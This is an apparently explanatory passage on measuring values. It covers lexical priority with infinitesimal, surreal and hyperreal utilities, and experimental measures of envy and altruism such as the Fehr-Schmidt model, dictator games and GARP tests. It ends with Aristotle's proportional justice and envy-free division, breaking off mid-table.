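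Rizza obtains ε from the compactness theorem, a result in logic. We take all the true statements about the real numbers in a simple formal language and add requirements, one for each real number, that together make a single number c greater than every real number. Any finite selection of these requirements can be met within the real numbers by making c large enough. The theorem then guarantees that some number system satisfies all the statements and requirements at once, and ε is 1/c in that system.

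### Hahn's theorem and power series

Some rankings need more than two levels. A person might put salvation above life, life above wealth, and so on without end. Early in the twentieth century, the Austrian mathematician Hans Hahn showed that ordered lists can represent every case where amounts can be ranked, added and subtracted in the usual way.

Hahn's theorem sorts amounts by order of magnitude. Two positive amounts have the same order of magnitude if some number of copies of each exceeds the other. Curing a headache and curing a cold might have the same order of magnitude, while saving a life has a higher one. The theorem represents each amount as a list with one real number for each order of magnitude. Of two amounts, the larger is the one whose list has the larger number at the highest order where the lists differ. There may be infinitely many orders, so the theorem only uses lists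 for which such a highest order always exists.

Pedersen and Alexander strengthen this result for amounts that we can also multiply by real numbers. They represent each amount by a power series instead of a list, such as 3 + 200ε − 7ε² + …, in which each power of ε stands for an order of magnitude. Power series can be multiplied and divided as well as added, so they form an ordered field. For example, 1/(1 + ε) = 1 − ε + ε² − ε³ + …. If all the nonzero amounts have the same order of magnitude, each series is a single real number, and the result is Hölder's theorem.

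Pedersen and Alexander apply this to preferences between gambles. Roughly, a person's preferences are coherent if no combination of exchanges they would accept is certain to leave them worse off. Pedersen and Alexander prove that coherent preferences with gaps can always be extended to coherent preferences without gaps. If there are no gaps and the gambles can be freely combined and rescaled, we can represent the preferences by expected utilities in an ordered field that contains the real numbers. This does not require the Archimedean axiom or any limit on how much a gamble can pay. So giving one good lexical priority over another need not make a person irrational in the sense of accepting exchanges that guarantee a loss.

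### Surreal utilities

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) uses John Conway's surreal numbers. Conway defined each number by two sets of previously defined numbers, with the new number lying above every member of the lower set and below every member of the upper set. For 0, both sets are empty. For 1, the lower set contains only 0 and the upper set is empty. For ω, the lower set contains all the whole numbers and the upper set is empty. Adding ω to that upper set gives ω − 1.

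The ordinary symbol ∞ can't do this, because ∞ − 1 = ∞. Suppose a coin toss gives an infinitely good result on heads. The table shows its expected value in four cases.

| Result on tails | With ∞ | With surreal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A gain of 10,000 | ∞ | ω/2 + 5,000 |
| Nothing | ∞ | ω/2 |
| A loss of 10,000 | ∞ | ω/2 − 5,000 |
| An equally great evil | Undefined | 0 |

The gambles clearly get worse from top to bottom, but ∞ can't represent this order. Chen and Rubio prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in which both utilities and probabilities can be surreal numbers. Its axioms are the usual ones, except that the probability in the continuity axiom can be surreal. When a person ranks three outcomes, this axiom requires some chance of getting the best rather than the worst that they would value the same as getting the middle one for certain. If saving a life is worth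 ω, curing a headache is worth 1 and doing neither is worth 0, that chance is 1/ω.

They apply the theorem to Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should live religiously because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs everything finite. Alan Hájek objected that half of ∞ is still ∞, so tossing a coin to decide whether to live religiously would be just as good as choosing to. With surreal numbers, the infinite reward is worth ω, and half of ω is less than ω, so the coin toss is worse.

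In their view, the wager still fails because different gods might offer infinite rewards for different ways of life. Suppose Zeus rewards only his own followers, Apollo rewards only atheists, and both punish everyone else infinitely, while Athena rewards everyone. If someone gives Zeus, Athena and Apollo probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%, and otherwise expects a finite life worth 100, following Zeus has an expected value of 0.7ω + 10 and atheism has −0.1ω + 10. With probabilities of 10%, 20% and 20%, following Zeus has 0.1ω + 50 and atheism has 0.3ω + 50. The best choice therefore depends on the evidence for each god, which the wager was supposed to make irrelevant.

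This shows that infinite values can be used in precise calculations, but only for choices with finitely many possible outcomes. The continuity axiom also excludes some lexical views. In one of Chen and Rubio's examples, Theresa thinks Odin is more likely than Ra to be the true god, and no amount of money would persuade her to switch to Ra. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the difference is worth 0.2ω, which exceeds any sum of money. But if the probabilities differed by only 1/ω, that difference would be worth 1, and a small payment would be enough to persuade her. Chen and Rubio acknowledge that their theory can't describe someone who would refuse the payment even then.

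### What the choice of numbers leaves open

Hájek also objected that if salvation is worth ω, it is far from the greatest possible good, since ω² is infinitely greater. Chen and Rubio reply that not every number has to represent a possible good. We can value an apple at 1 and salvation at ω, or an apple at ω and salvation at ω², and both represent the same preferences. Their reply is right, because multiplying every value by ω is like changing the unit of measurement.

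Rizza's construction leaves a similar choice, since any of the uncountably many infinitesimals gives a correct representation. We can also change the value of a life by a finite amount, say from ω to ω + 10,000,000. Policy A then becomes 3ω + 30,000,200 and policy B becomes 2ω + 25,000,000. This preserves every ranking and sum, but A now has the larger finite part, whereas B did before. So when policies save different numbers of lives, comparing their finite parts alone is meaningless.

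These choices cause no problems when we add finitely many values, but they can when we add infinitely many. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) calculates infinite sums with hyperreal numbers, another system with infinitely large and infinitely small members. We can write each hyperreal as an infinite sequence of real numbers, and ω is the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. An ultrafilter specifies which sets are large, and there are many ultrafilters to choose from.

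Suppose the years of an endless life are worth 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on. The running total is 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. If the odd positions form a large set, the life is worth ω/2 + 1/2. If the even positions do, it is worth −ω/2. So whether the life is infinitely good or infinitely bad depends on the choice of ultrafilter, which has nothing to do with the life. The paper's solution is to accept only conclusions that hold for every ultrafilter. For example, adding 7 to the value of one year always makes the life better by exactly 7, even though it is indeterminate whether the life is good. Broome's treatment of vagueness similarly accepts what is true on every sharpening.

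### A one-in-a-million chance

Lexical priority has a serious drawback when outcomes are uncertain, because a tiny chance of the greater good can outweigh a huge amount of the lesser one. Suppose a hospital can either cure a billion headaches for certain or fund a treatment with a one-in-a-million chance of saving one life. If curing a headache is worth 1 and saving a life is worth ω, the treatment has an expected value of ω/1,000,000, which is greater than a billion because ω is greater than a million billion. If saving a life were instead worth curing 10 million headaches, the treatment would be worth curing only 10.

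Almost everything a hospital does affects the chance that somebody dies. If saving lives has lexical priority over curing headaches, curing headaches matters only when two options have exactly the same expected number of deaths, which almost never happens. Few people give survival this priority in their own lives. Most will drive across town for a better dinner, although the drive slightly increases their risk of being killed.

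Huemer considers two other rules for defenders of a higher good. The first gives the higher good priority only when it is certain to be at stake, but hardly anything is certain, so the priority would hardly ever apply. The second ignores chances below some threshold. Suppose the higher good is a great work of art, the threshold is 1%, and $20,000 could either help poor people or support two struggling artists. Each artist needs $10,000 and has a 0.9% chance of producing a masterpiece. Each artist's chance is below the threshold, so under this rule each $10,000 would do more good for the poor. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%, so supporting both is better than helping the poor. The rule therefore implies that each gift is a mistake, whether or not we make the other, but that making both is right.

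The same problem affects absolute prohibitions. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to punish someone known to be innocent. If each convicted person has a 0.9% chance of being innocent, every conviction falls below a 1% risk threshold, but after 100 convictions there is about a 60% chance that at least one innocent person has gone to prison.

One reply is to apply the threshold to a whole plan rather than to each act. This deals with the two artists, but small risks add up over a lifetime or the history of a court, so the plan will usually exceed the threshold and the higher good will again decide everything. Another problem, as Barrington (2022) points out, is that if some amount of a lesser good can justify a small risk of violating a duty, it seems a larger amount should justify a larger risk, and then the duty is not absolute. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that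 lexical theories can still give satisfactory guidance, but any such theory must give up the rule of multiplying values by their probabilities.

Absolutists could also limit their rule to what people intend, since people may know their own intentions for certain. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but may be sure that killing them isn't the intention. Huemer replies that this doesn't cover cases where we intend to harm someone who might be innocent. Limiting the rule to intentions also doesn't help with goods such as life or art, where what matters is the outcome.

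Infinitesimal probabilities would solve the problem. If a life is worth ω headaches, a 1/ω chance of saving one is worth only one headache. But a chance of one in a million is not infinitesimal, and ordinary evidence can't make it so, because such evidence only multiplies the odds by a positive real number. A person would have to assign the possibility an infinitesimal probability from the start. This may be reasonable for a particular ticket winning an infinite lottery, but not for the risk of dying in a car.

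### The gradual sequence

A second difficulty arises even when all outcomes are certain. Thornley credits versions of the argument to Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, Karsten Klint Jensen, and Nebel. The argument can use a series of pains like those Temkin and Rachels used against transitivity. Suppose a hundred kinds of pain range from torture to a mild headache, each slightly milder than the one before.

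1. Assume that some amount of torture, say a day, is worse than any amount of mild headache.
2. Going down the series, there must be a first pain, say number 40, such that some amount of torture is worse than any amount of it. For simplicity, let that amount also be a day.
3. This is not true of pain 39. If the ranking is complete, some amount of pain 39 is therefore at least as bad as the day of torture.
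4. By transitivity, that amount of pain 39 is worse than any amount of pain 40.

The two pains are almost equally intense, yet no amount of the milder one can match a certain amount of the other. The ordered lists give an even stronger result, since a single life whose first entry is 1 is better than any number of lives whose first entry is 0, however similar they are in other ways.

Carlson replies that the steps may not all be slight. More pleasure can always slightly improve a life that contains only pleasure, but to become very good, that life needs a new kind of good, such as friendship or knowledge, and adding one may never be a slight improvement. Knutsson suggests restating the argument with small changes in the facts. We could, for instance, shorten a lifelong friendship one minute at a time. Carlson would then have to say that one of those minutes makes an infinite difference, which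 is not much easier to believe.

Others place the break at a recognisable boundary. Justin Klocksiem proposes the line between discomfort and real pain, and Mozaffar Qizilbash points out that categories such as "serious illness" are vague. Vagueness may make the break hard to locate exactly, but it doesn't explain why crossing the line should matter so much. Nothing important changes when losing one more grain stops a heap from being a heap, but the change at this line would outweigh any number of headaches.

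Weak superiority is easier to accept if the total badness of a pain has a limit, however many cases of it there are. Suppose n cases of one pain have a total badness of 101 × n/(n + 1), and n cases of a slightly milder pain have a total badness of 100 × n/(n + 1). A hundred cases of the worse pain have a badness of exactly 100, which no number of cases of the milder pain can reach. Real numbers can therefore represent a series of pains in which each is weakly superior in badness to the next, without any sudden jump.

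Putting an upper limit on the total badness of headaches can violate independence, the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on people it doesn't affect. Suppose n headaches have a badness of 100 × n/(n + 1) and Lena's sprained ankle has a badness of 20. Ten headaches have a badness of about 91, so they are worse than the ankle. But if 990 other people already have headaches, ten more add only about 0.001, so the ankle is worse. Whether we should treat the ankle or the ten headaches would then depend on how many strangers have headaches, which is hard to accept when nothing we do affects those strangers.

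If we instead give up completeness, step 3 no longer follows, because the day of torture and a large amount of pain 39 might be incomparable. The argument then shows only that there is some amount of pain 39 that no amount of pain 40 is worse than. But Thornley shows that the incomparability would have to be extensive. There would be some good life such that one life of that kind is not worse than a billion lives that are only slightly less good. If the lives are so similar, this is almost as surprising as a sharp break.

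Thornley also argues that Archimedean views face the same problem. On an ordinary additive scale, a life worth 0.01 is nearly the same as one worth −0.01, but any number of the first is better than any number of the second. So giving up lexical priority doesn't remove every sharp break. But the parallel is imperfect, because we already expect adding good lives and adding bad lives to have opposite effects. A defender of higher goods needs another boundary that matters as much as the one between good and bad. Baker has since raised a different objection, based on how good and bad lives seem able to outweigh one another.

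## How envy and altruism are measured in experiments

Economists usually give people money to divide and infer numbers for envy and altruism from the choices. They seldom ask people how envious or altruistic they are. Most of these experiments use variants of two games.

### The ultimatum and dictator games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent, and a selfish proposer who expected this would offer only that. In the dictator game, the second player can't refuse, so a selfish dictator would keep everything.

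*Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Proposers in the ultimatum game offer 40% of the money on average, and responders refuse 16% of positive offers. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less. In the dictator game, 64% of people give something, and the average gift is 28% of the money. A newer meta-analysis of 136 experimental conditions, *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game* (Doñate-Buendía, García-Gallego and Petrović, 2022), found a similar average of 29.6%, which *Synchronous Smiles and Hearts* uses as a benchmark. Few dictators give close to these averages, because the most common gifts are nothing and half. *Aging and wisdom* reports that those who give anything give about 43%.

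The difference between what proposers offer in the ultimatum game (40%) and what dictators give (28%) suggests that proposers partly fear a refusal. *Social preferences across different populations* compares 96 results from ultimatum games with 144 from dictator games and finds that this difference depends on where people live. In less developed countries, the data do not show that proposers offer more than dictators give.

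An offer in the ultimatum game is therefore a poor measure of altruism. Refusals look more promising as a measure of envy, since a responder who turns down 2 euros out of 10 gives up that money to stop the proposer from getting 8.

### The Fehr-Schmidt formula

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, turn this idea into a formula. If player i receives xᵢ and the other player receives xⱼ, player i's utility is

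Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Each "max" is the gap between the players if that gap is positive and 0 otherwise, so at most one of the two terms applies at a time. α measures how much player i dislikes being behind, and β how much player i dislikes being ahead. Economists often call α envy and β guilt. If Lena gets 3 euros, Omar gets 7 and Lena's α is 0.5, her utility is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.

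Fehr and Schmidt assume that α ≥ β and 0 ≤ β < 1. They exclude a β of 1 because they find it implausible that someone would be willing to throw away a euro just to be one euro less ahead.

The formula gives the smallest share that a responder will accept:

1. Let the total be 1 and the offer be s, which is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s.
2. Accepting has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing has a utility of 0, because both players get nothing and there is no gap.
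3. The responder accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least 0. Rearranging gives s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, so s must be at least α/(1 + 2α).

With an α of 0.5, the smallest acceptable share is 0.5/2, or 25%. If the two players split 10 euros this way, the responder gets 2.50 and the proposer 7.50, a gap of 5 euros. The gap lowers the responder's utility by 0.5 × 5 = 2.50, which cancels the gain from the money.

Fehr and Schmidt chose four values of α to match earlier results from ultimatum games.

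| α | Smallest acceptable share | Assumed proportion of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 44% | 10% |

The smallest acceptable share stays below half however large α is, because an equal split leaves no gap to dislike. Experimenters usually obtain α from the ultimatum game by finding a responder's smallest acceptable share, s, and calculating α = s/(1 − 2s).

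The dictator game reveals less about β. Each euro that a dictator gives away costs one euro but narrows the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile only if 2β is greater than 1. The formula therefore predicts that dictators give half if their β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. This matches the two most common gifts, but many people give amounts in between, such as 20%. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that a straight-line formula can't explain such gifts.

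Assuming that β is not negative also excludes people who enjoy being ahead. In the investment game that Lunkenheimer and colleagues describe, the lone investor gains 1.5 from being ahead by 1, which corresponds to a β of −1.5. Fehr and Schmidt believe that people with a negative β exist, but argue that such people hardly affect the results of the games studied in their paper.

### What α measures

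The number α is a rate of exchange between money and relative standing. With an α of 0.5, being one dollar further behind is as bad as losing 50 cents. α also determines how much someone will pay to reduce another person's payoff. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that a player who is behind and has an α of 4 will give up a dollar if this costs the other player $1.25. With an α of 0.5, the other player would have to lose $3.

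Because money is on both sides of the exchange, α is a pure number and stays the same whether we count in euros or cents. If Lena's α is 1 and Omar's is 0.5, we can therefore meaningfully say that hers is twice as large. But this compares the trades they would make, not how envious they feel. If we multiply all of Lena's utilities by 3, her choices and her α stay the same. She could therefore feel both the loss of money and the pain of being behind three times as strongly as someone else with the same α. A high α could also mean that she cares little about money.

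The formula also assumes that the rate of exchange is constant, so that someone who refuses less than 25% of 10 euros would also refuse less than 25% of 1,000. Experiments with larger stakes have roughly tested this. In the United States, 83% of proposers offered between 40% and 50% of $10, and 74% offered that share of $100. In Indonesia, 66% did so with 40,000 rupiah and 57% with 200,000, which was about three months' income for the participants. Proposers therefore seem to expect responders to demand a fairly similar share when much more money is at stake.

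A more serious problem is that responders may refuse low offers to punish the proposer for being mean, rather than out of envy. They would then refuse 2 euros from a greedy person but accept the same split from a lottery. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) covers 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles. The average α was 0.63 in games where the other player's actions also affected the outcome, such as the ultimatum game, but only 0.12 when people simply chose between ways of dividing money. An α of 0.12 would correspond to a smallest acceptable share of about 10%, compared with 28% for an α of 0.63. Much of what economists call envy in the ultimatum game is therefore probably a response to how the other player behaved.

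When Nunnari and Pozzi gave more weight to the more precise estimates, the average was 0.467 for α, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. For β, the average was 0.331, with a corresponding range of 0.266 to 0.396. The individual estimates vary much more than these ranges for the averages. Those of α run from −0.46 to 4.5, and 57 of the 145 are zero or negative. Contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption, α was larger than β in only 57 of the 140 cases with estimates of both.

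### Predicting behaviour in other games

Lunkenheimer and colleagues object that numbers for envy explain behaviour in hindsight but do little to predict it. Fehr and Schmidt address this by taking the numbers from one game and using them in others.

In one market experiment, nine proposers each make an offer to a single responder, who accepts or refuses the highest one. In all four countries where this was tested, the responder ended up with almost all the money after five or six rounds, although people in the same countries shared fairly equally in the ultimatum game. The formula explains both results. A proposer who is outbid gets nothing and ends up behind the responder anyway, so even a very envious proposer will outbid the others.

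This shows that people can prefer equality and still compete ruthlessly. But it does not test the values of α and β, because the formula predicts the same outcome for every pair that Fehr and Schmidt allow, including zero for both.

*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) reports a stricter test, in which the same people played four games. Each person's α came from the smallest offer they would accept in a £20 ultimatum game. For β, people chose between keeping all £20 and an equal split of varying size. Someone indifferent between keeping £20 and both players getting £12 has a β of 1 − 12/20, or 0.4.

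The third game was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Both players get £14 if they cooperate and £10 if they don't. If only one cooperates, that player gets £7 and the other gets £17. If the first player cooperates, the second can cooperate too, for a utility of 14, or exploit the first player, for a utility of 17 − 10β. Cooperating is better for the second player if β is above 0.3.

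In the fourth game, each player had £10 and could put any part of it into a common fund that paid each player 70p for every pound contributed. Contributing £1 therefore costs a player 30p and gives the other player 70p, so people with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing.

The table shows the results for the 61 people whose answers gave a clear α and β. The first row excludes the two people who offered more than half in the ultimatum game.

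| Choice | Who should make it | Number who should | Number who did | Of those who should, how many did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 |
| Contribute nothing to the fund | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Cooperate as first player | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 |
| Exploit a cooperative first player | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 |

In the first three rows, the differences between the predicted and actual totals could be due to chance. But the formula is mostly wrong about which people would behave as predicted. Of the 20 people predicted to contribute nothing, 13 contributed. The first players predicted to cooperate did so no more often than the others (10 out of 30, against 11 out of 31), though this prediction assumes that they knew how β was distributed among the participants. In the last row, far more people exploited a cooperative partner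 than the formula predicts, but those with a low β were more likely to do so, as it predicts.

Unequal steps on the scale can't explain these failures. Blanco and colleagues used rank correlations to test whether people with a higher α or β behaved differently. These correlations depend only on the order of the numbers, so stretching or squeezing the scale of α or β wouldn't change them.

People do seem to carry some disposition from one game to another. Nine of the 61 were cooperative in all the games, and eleven were uncooperative in all of them. Those who cooperated as second players also tended to contribute more to the fund and to make higher offers. But α and β capture little of this disposition. Blanco and colleagues suggest that different games bring out different motives, such as a dislike of inequality in one and a wish to return favours in another.

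Later research found that even the description of a game affects the results. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) analysed 39 experiments with a version of the dictator game in which the money initially belongs to the other player and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible outcomes are the same as in the usual game, but dictators left the other player 35.5% of the money on average, compared with 27.5% when they decided how much to give. If we used either percentage as a measure of altruism, we would have to say which version of the game it came from.

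Cochard and Flage examined games in which people share a loss. For example, each player might start with $10, and together they must give up $10. The final amounts can be the same as in the usual game, where players split $10. Across 33 studies, dictators were slightly more generous when sharing losses than when sharing gains, and responders in the ultimatum game demanded more.

The Fehr-Schmidt formula implies that neither change should matter, because it contains only the final amounts. Cochard and Flage add one number for how much more people dislike losses than they like equal gains, and another for how much more they dislike inequality when sharing losses than when sharing gains. The extended formula can fit greater generosity if the second number is larger. But theory alone doesn't determine which is larger, so the objection about hindsight still applies until someone estimates both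 numbers in one experiment and uses them to predict the results of another.

The measure also varies over time. *Second-to-Fourth Digit Ratio Has a Non-Monotonic Impact on Altruism* reports an experiment in which people gave away 32.4% of 5 euros in October 2010 but 17.8% in May 2011. Among those who took part both times, the correlation between the two gifts was 0.33. A single gift is therefore a weak predictor of how generous the same person will be a few months later.

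Some predictions about groups succeed, so Lunkenheimer and colleagues are wrong that such numbers can only explain the past. Their doubts about predicting what a particular person will do are justified, however. An economist who knows the distribution of α and β in a population can often say roughly how many people will cooperate, but can't reliably predict whether Lena will.

### Giving at different prices

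In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether people's altruistic choices fit any utility function at all. They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide with a stranger and varied how many points a token was worth to each person. In one task, each of 40 tokens was worth 3 points if the student kept it and 1 point if the student passed it on. In another, each token was worth 1 point if kept and 3 points if passed on. To give the stranger one point, the student had to give up 3 points in the first task and a third of a point in the second.

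The test checks whether a person's choices contradict each other. Suppose Lena passes on 36 tokens in the first task, so that she gets 12 points and the stranger gets 36. She could have had 36 points for herself and 12 for the stranger, with tokens to spare, so she seems to prefer the first result. In the second task she passes on only 4 tokens, which gives her 36 points and the stranger 12. This time she could have had the first result, again with tokens to spare. Her choices imply that each result is better than the other, so no utility function that rises with both people's points can describe them.

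Contradictions can also form a cycle across several choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids all such contradictions. The economists Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian showed that choices of this kind satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits them.

Of the 176 students, 158 never violated any version of the rule. Most of the other 18 would have passed with a tiny change in one choice, and only 3 had serious violations, so Andreoni and Miller conclude that over 98% were consistent. The test is reasonably demanding, because 78% of people choosing at random would have violated the rule in the sessions with eight tasks, and 95% in the session with eleven.

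Forty students always kept everything, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. Andreoni and Miller matched each of the other students to the closest of these patterns. In total, 47% were selfish or nearly so, 30% leaned towards equality, and 22% leaned towards the largest total payoff.

Passing the test shows that a person has a stable ranking of outcomes, but not that they are altruistic, since the 40 completely selfish students passed too. The utility function represents only this ranking. For a student who always equalises payoffs, we can use the smaller of the two payoffs as the utility. An outcome with 30 points each then has a utility of 30, and one with 10 points each has a utility of 10. Cubing the utilities gives 27,000 and 1,000 but predicts the same choices. So we can't say that the first outcome is three times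 as good for the student, or add this utility to someone else's.

We can compare how much people give at a particular price, but this need not produce a single ranking of people, because the order can change with the price. Suppose Lena always equalises payoffs and Omar always maximises the total. If each dollar given up adds more than a dollar to the recipient's payoff, Omar gives everything and Lena gives only part, but if it adds less than a dollar, Omar gives nothing and Lena still gives part.

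| What each of the 40 tokens is worth | Tokens Lena passes on | Tokens Omar passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points kept, 1 point passed on | 30 | 0 |
| 1 point kept, 3 points passed on | 10 | 40 |

Lena gives more than Omar when giving is expensive, but less when it is cheap. If "more altruistic" means giving more at every price, neither is more altruistic, and they aren't equally altruistic either. The usual dictator game doesn't reveal this problem because it uses only one price, with each token worth the same to both people.

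Andreoni and Miller also tested their results against other experiments. They used the students' utility functions to predict that between 6% and 22% of people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and in an earlier study 20% did. This is again a prediction about a group, and the range is wide.

Some of the students also did tasks that could measure envy more directly than the ultimatum game does. In one task, a student held 10 tokens, a stranger held 130, and the student decided how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. At 10 cents, the student would get $1 and the stranger $13. Each extra cent per token gives the student 10 cents more but widens the gap by $1.20. According to the Fehr-Schmidt formula, students with an α below 1/12 should choose 10 cents, and those with a higher α should choose 0.

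Of the 34 students who did this task, 27 chose the full 10 cents, so their α was at most 1/12. Yet most responders in the ultimatum game refuse an offer of 20%, which requires an α of at least 1/3. The results probably differ because nobody in this task had made an unfair offer, which supports the view that refusals are largely punishment. The other seven students chose 5 cents on average. The formula can't explain a choice between the two extremes, but these students seem to have been envious enough to give up money to narrow the gap.

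### Questionnaires about altruism and envy

Experiments are too expensive for comparing whole countries, so for the Global Preferences Survey, published in 2018, Armin Falk and colleagues asked 80,000 people in 76 countries two questions about altruism. People rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and said how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received a sum of money (1,000 euros in the German version).

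The researchers had first tested many questions on students in Bonn, who also made choices with real money. They kept the questions that best predicted these choices, which for altruism were donations to charity. This is better evidence than a correlation with other questionnaires, because it connects the answers to choices about real money. But it does not show that the steps on the first question's scale are equal, or that people in 76 countries use the scale the same way as students in one German city.

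Psychologists who study envy as a feeling also use questionnaires. The Dispositional Envy Scale, which Richard Smith and colleagues published in 1999, has eight statements, such as "I feel envy every day". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The scale is closer than α to what most people mean by envy, since someone can feel envious without being willing to pay to make another person worse off.

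The total score depends on which statements the researchers chose. In the earlier example of Lena's mild daily envy and Omar's rare but fierce envy, Lena will agree with the statement about daily envy and Omar won't. A statement about how badly envy hurts when it comes could put Omar ahead. The questionnaire therefore ranks Lena and Omar without establishing how many mild episodes equal a fierce one.

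### Averages and sums of the results

The measures differ in what their numbers represent, and therefore in what we can do with them.

| Measure | What a higher number represents | Type of scale | What we can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift in the dictator game | A larger gift in that version of the game | Ratio scale for money, at most ordinal for altruism | Amounts of money |
| α and β | A higher price for being behind or ahead | Pure numbers, but not a scale of feelings | One person's gains and losses, in that person's money |
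| Utility in Andreoni and Miller's test | An outcome that this person prefers | Ordinal | Nothing |
| Survey score for altruism | Greater reported willingness to give | Ordinal unless the steps pass further tests | Nothing without such tests |
| Questionnaire score for envy | Stronger agreement with the statements | Ordinal unless the steps pass further tests | Nothing without such tests |

A group with a higher average α can demand less on average in the ultimatum game. Suppose one pair of people have α values of 0 and 4, and another pair both have a value of 1. The first pair has the higher average α, 2 against 1. But the smallest shares they will accept are 0% and 44%, an average of 22%, while the second pair both demand 33%. Both ways of averaging are correct, but the average α describes rates of exchange, while the average smallest share describes demands in the game. We can't tell from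 either which pair is more envious, and the same limit applies to Nunnari and Pozzi's average α of 0.467.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula for larger groups combines a person's envy of several others. It adds up the gaps between the person and everyone who has more, multiplies the total by α and divides by the number of other players. Suppose Lena has 10 euros and Omar has 20. Being behind lowers Lena's utility by 10α. If Ruth joins them with 10 euros, it lowers Lena's utility by only 5α, although Lena has no reason to envy Ruth. On an additive scale, Ruth's arrival would change nothing. The formula therefore averages envy, as mixing averages temperatures. Fehr and Schmidt divide by the number of other players so that inequality doesn't matter more just because the group is larger, but they don't test whether feelings work this way.

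Envy and altruism can be added within one person's choices because both are measured in the same money, with opposite signs. A negative α describes someone who is pleased when a richer person gains, which Nunnari and Pozzi interpret as altruism or a concern for the total. Suppose Lena's envy makes each extra euro for Omar, who is richer, as bad as losing 20 cents, while her affection for him makes it as good as gaining 20 cents. Her α is then 0, the same as that of someone who doesn't care about Omar at all. Her choices show only the sum of the two motives, so a researcher would need a situation in which only one is at work to separate them.

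## How justice is measured

The numbers α and β describe what people will pay to avoid unequal shares, not whether the shares are just. Philosophers and economists have proposed formal tests for whether a division is just. Some need ratios, while others need only each person's own ranking.

### Aristotle's proportion

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a distribution is just when people's shares are in proportion to their merit. For two people and two shares, the ratio between the shares must equal the ratio between the people's merits. Suppose Lena and Omar earn 900 euros together, and their merit is the number of hours they worked. If Lena worked 30 hours and Omar worked 60, she should get 300 euros and he should get 600.

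Proportional division requires a ratio scale of merit. With only a ranking, we would know that Omar should get more, but not how much more. An interval scale isn't enough either, because moving its zero could change the merit scores from 30 and 60 to 20 and 50, and Lena's share would fall to about 257 euros.

Aristotle observed that everyone wants shares to follow merit, but that people disagree about what merit is. Supporters of democracy identify it with being free, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence. Free status is easy to measure because a person either has it or lacks it, so all free citizens get equal shares. Wealth already has a ratio scale, though this doesn't make it a better standard of justice. Excellence is much harder to measure, because it is unclear what would make one person twice as excellent as another.

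Aristotle also adds each person to their share and says that the two sums have the same ratio as before. This ratio is the same in any units. Lena's 30 hours and 300 euros make 330, and Omar's 60 hours and 600 euros make 660. If we count in cents, the sums are 30,030 and 60,060, but the ratio is still one to two because Omar's hours and money are both twice Lena's. The statement about the ratio therefore passes Suppes and Zinnes's test, although the sums themselves represent nothing.

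Aristotle has a simpler rule for correcting wrongs. If Omar takes 100 euros from Lena, a judge should restore 100 euros to her, whatever the merits of either person. The judge needs to measure gains and losses, but not merit.

### Division without envy

In 1967 the economist Duncan Foley proposed a test that does not depend on merit. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers anyone else's share to their own. *Equity with Dedicated Factors* (2019) traces the idea to Jan Tinbergen in 1946. "Envy" here means a preference, not a feeling, so it is unrelated to questionnaire scores or to α.

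In *Envy-free is fair enough*, Bartkowiak writes the condition as uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ), where Aᵢ is person i's share, Aⱼ is anyone else's and uᵢ is person i's utility. Each inequality uses only one person's utilities, so the same divisions stay envy-free if we relabel Lena's utilities in one way and Omar's in another, as long as each keeps its order. *FairDivision Notes* doesn't use utilities and requires each person to find their own share at least as good as every other. This is slightly stricter than Foley's wording when someone can't rank two shares. If Lena can't rank her share against Omar's, she doesn't prefer his, but she doesn't find her own at least as good either.

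Suppose Lena and Omar inherit a car, a piano and 2,000 euros. Both prefer the car to the piano, but Lena would choose the piano with the 2,000 euros over the car, while Omar would still choose the car. If she gets the piano and the money and he gets the car, neither envies the other. We can find this division by asking each of them to make one choice, without comparing her enjoyment of the piano with his enjoyment of the car. The division would be envy-free even if Omar ended up much happier than Lena.

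We could compare divisions that aren't envy-free by counting the envious people or by measuring how much more they value the other share than their own. Suppose Lena values the car at 1,000 euros more than the piano and Omar values it at 3,000 euros more, whatever else they have.

| Lena's share | Omar's share | Who is envious | How much better they find the other share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and 2,000 euros | Car | Nobody | – |
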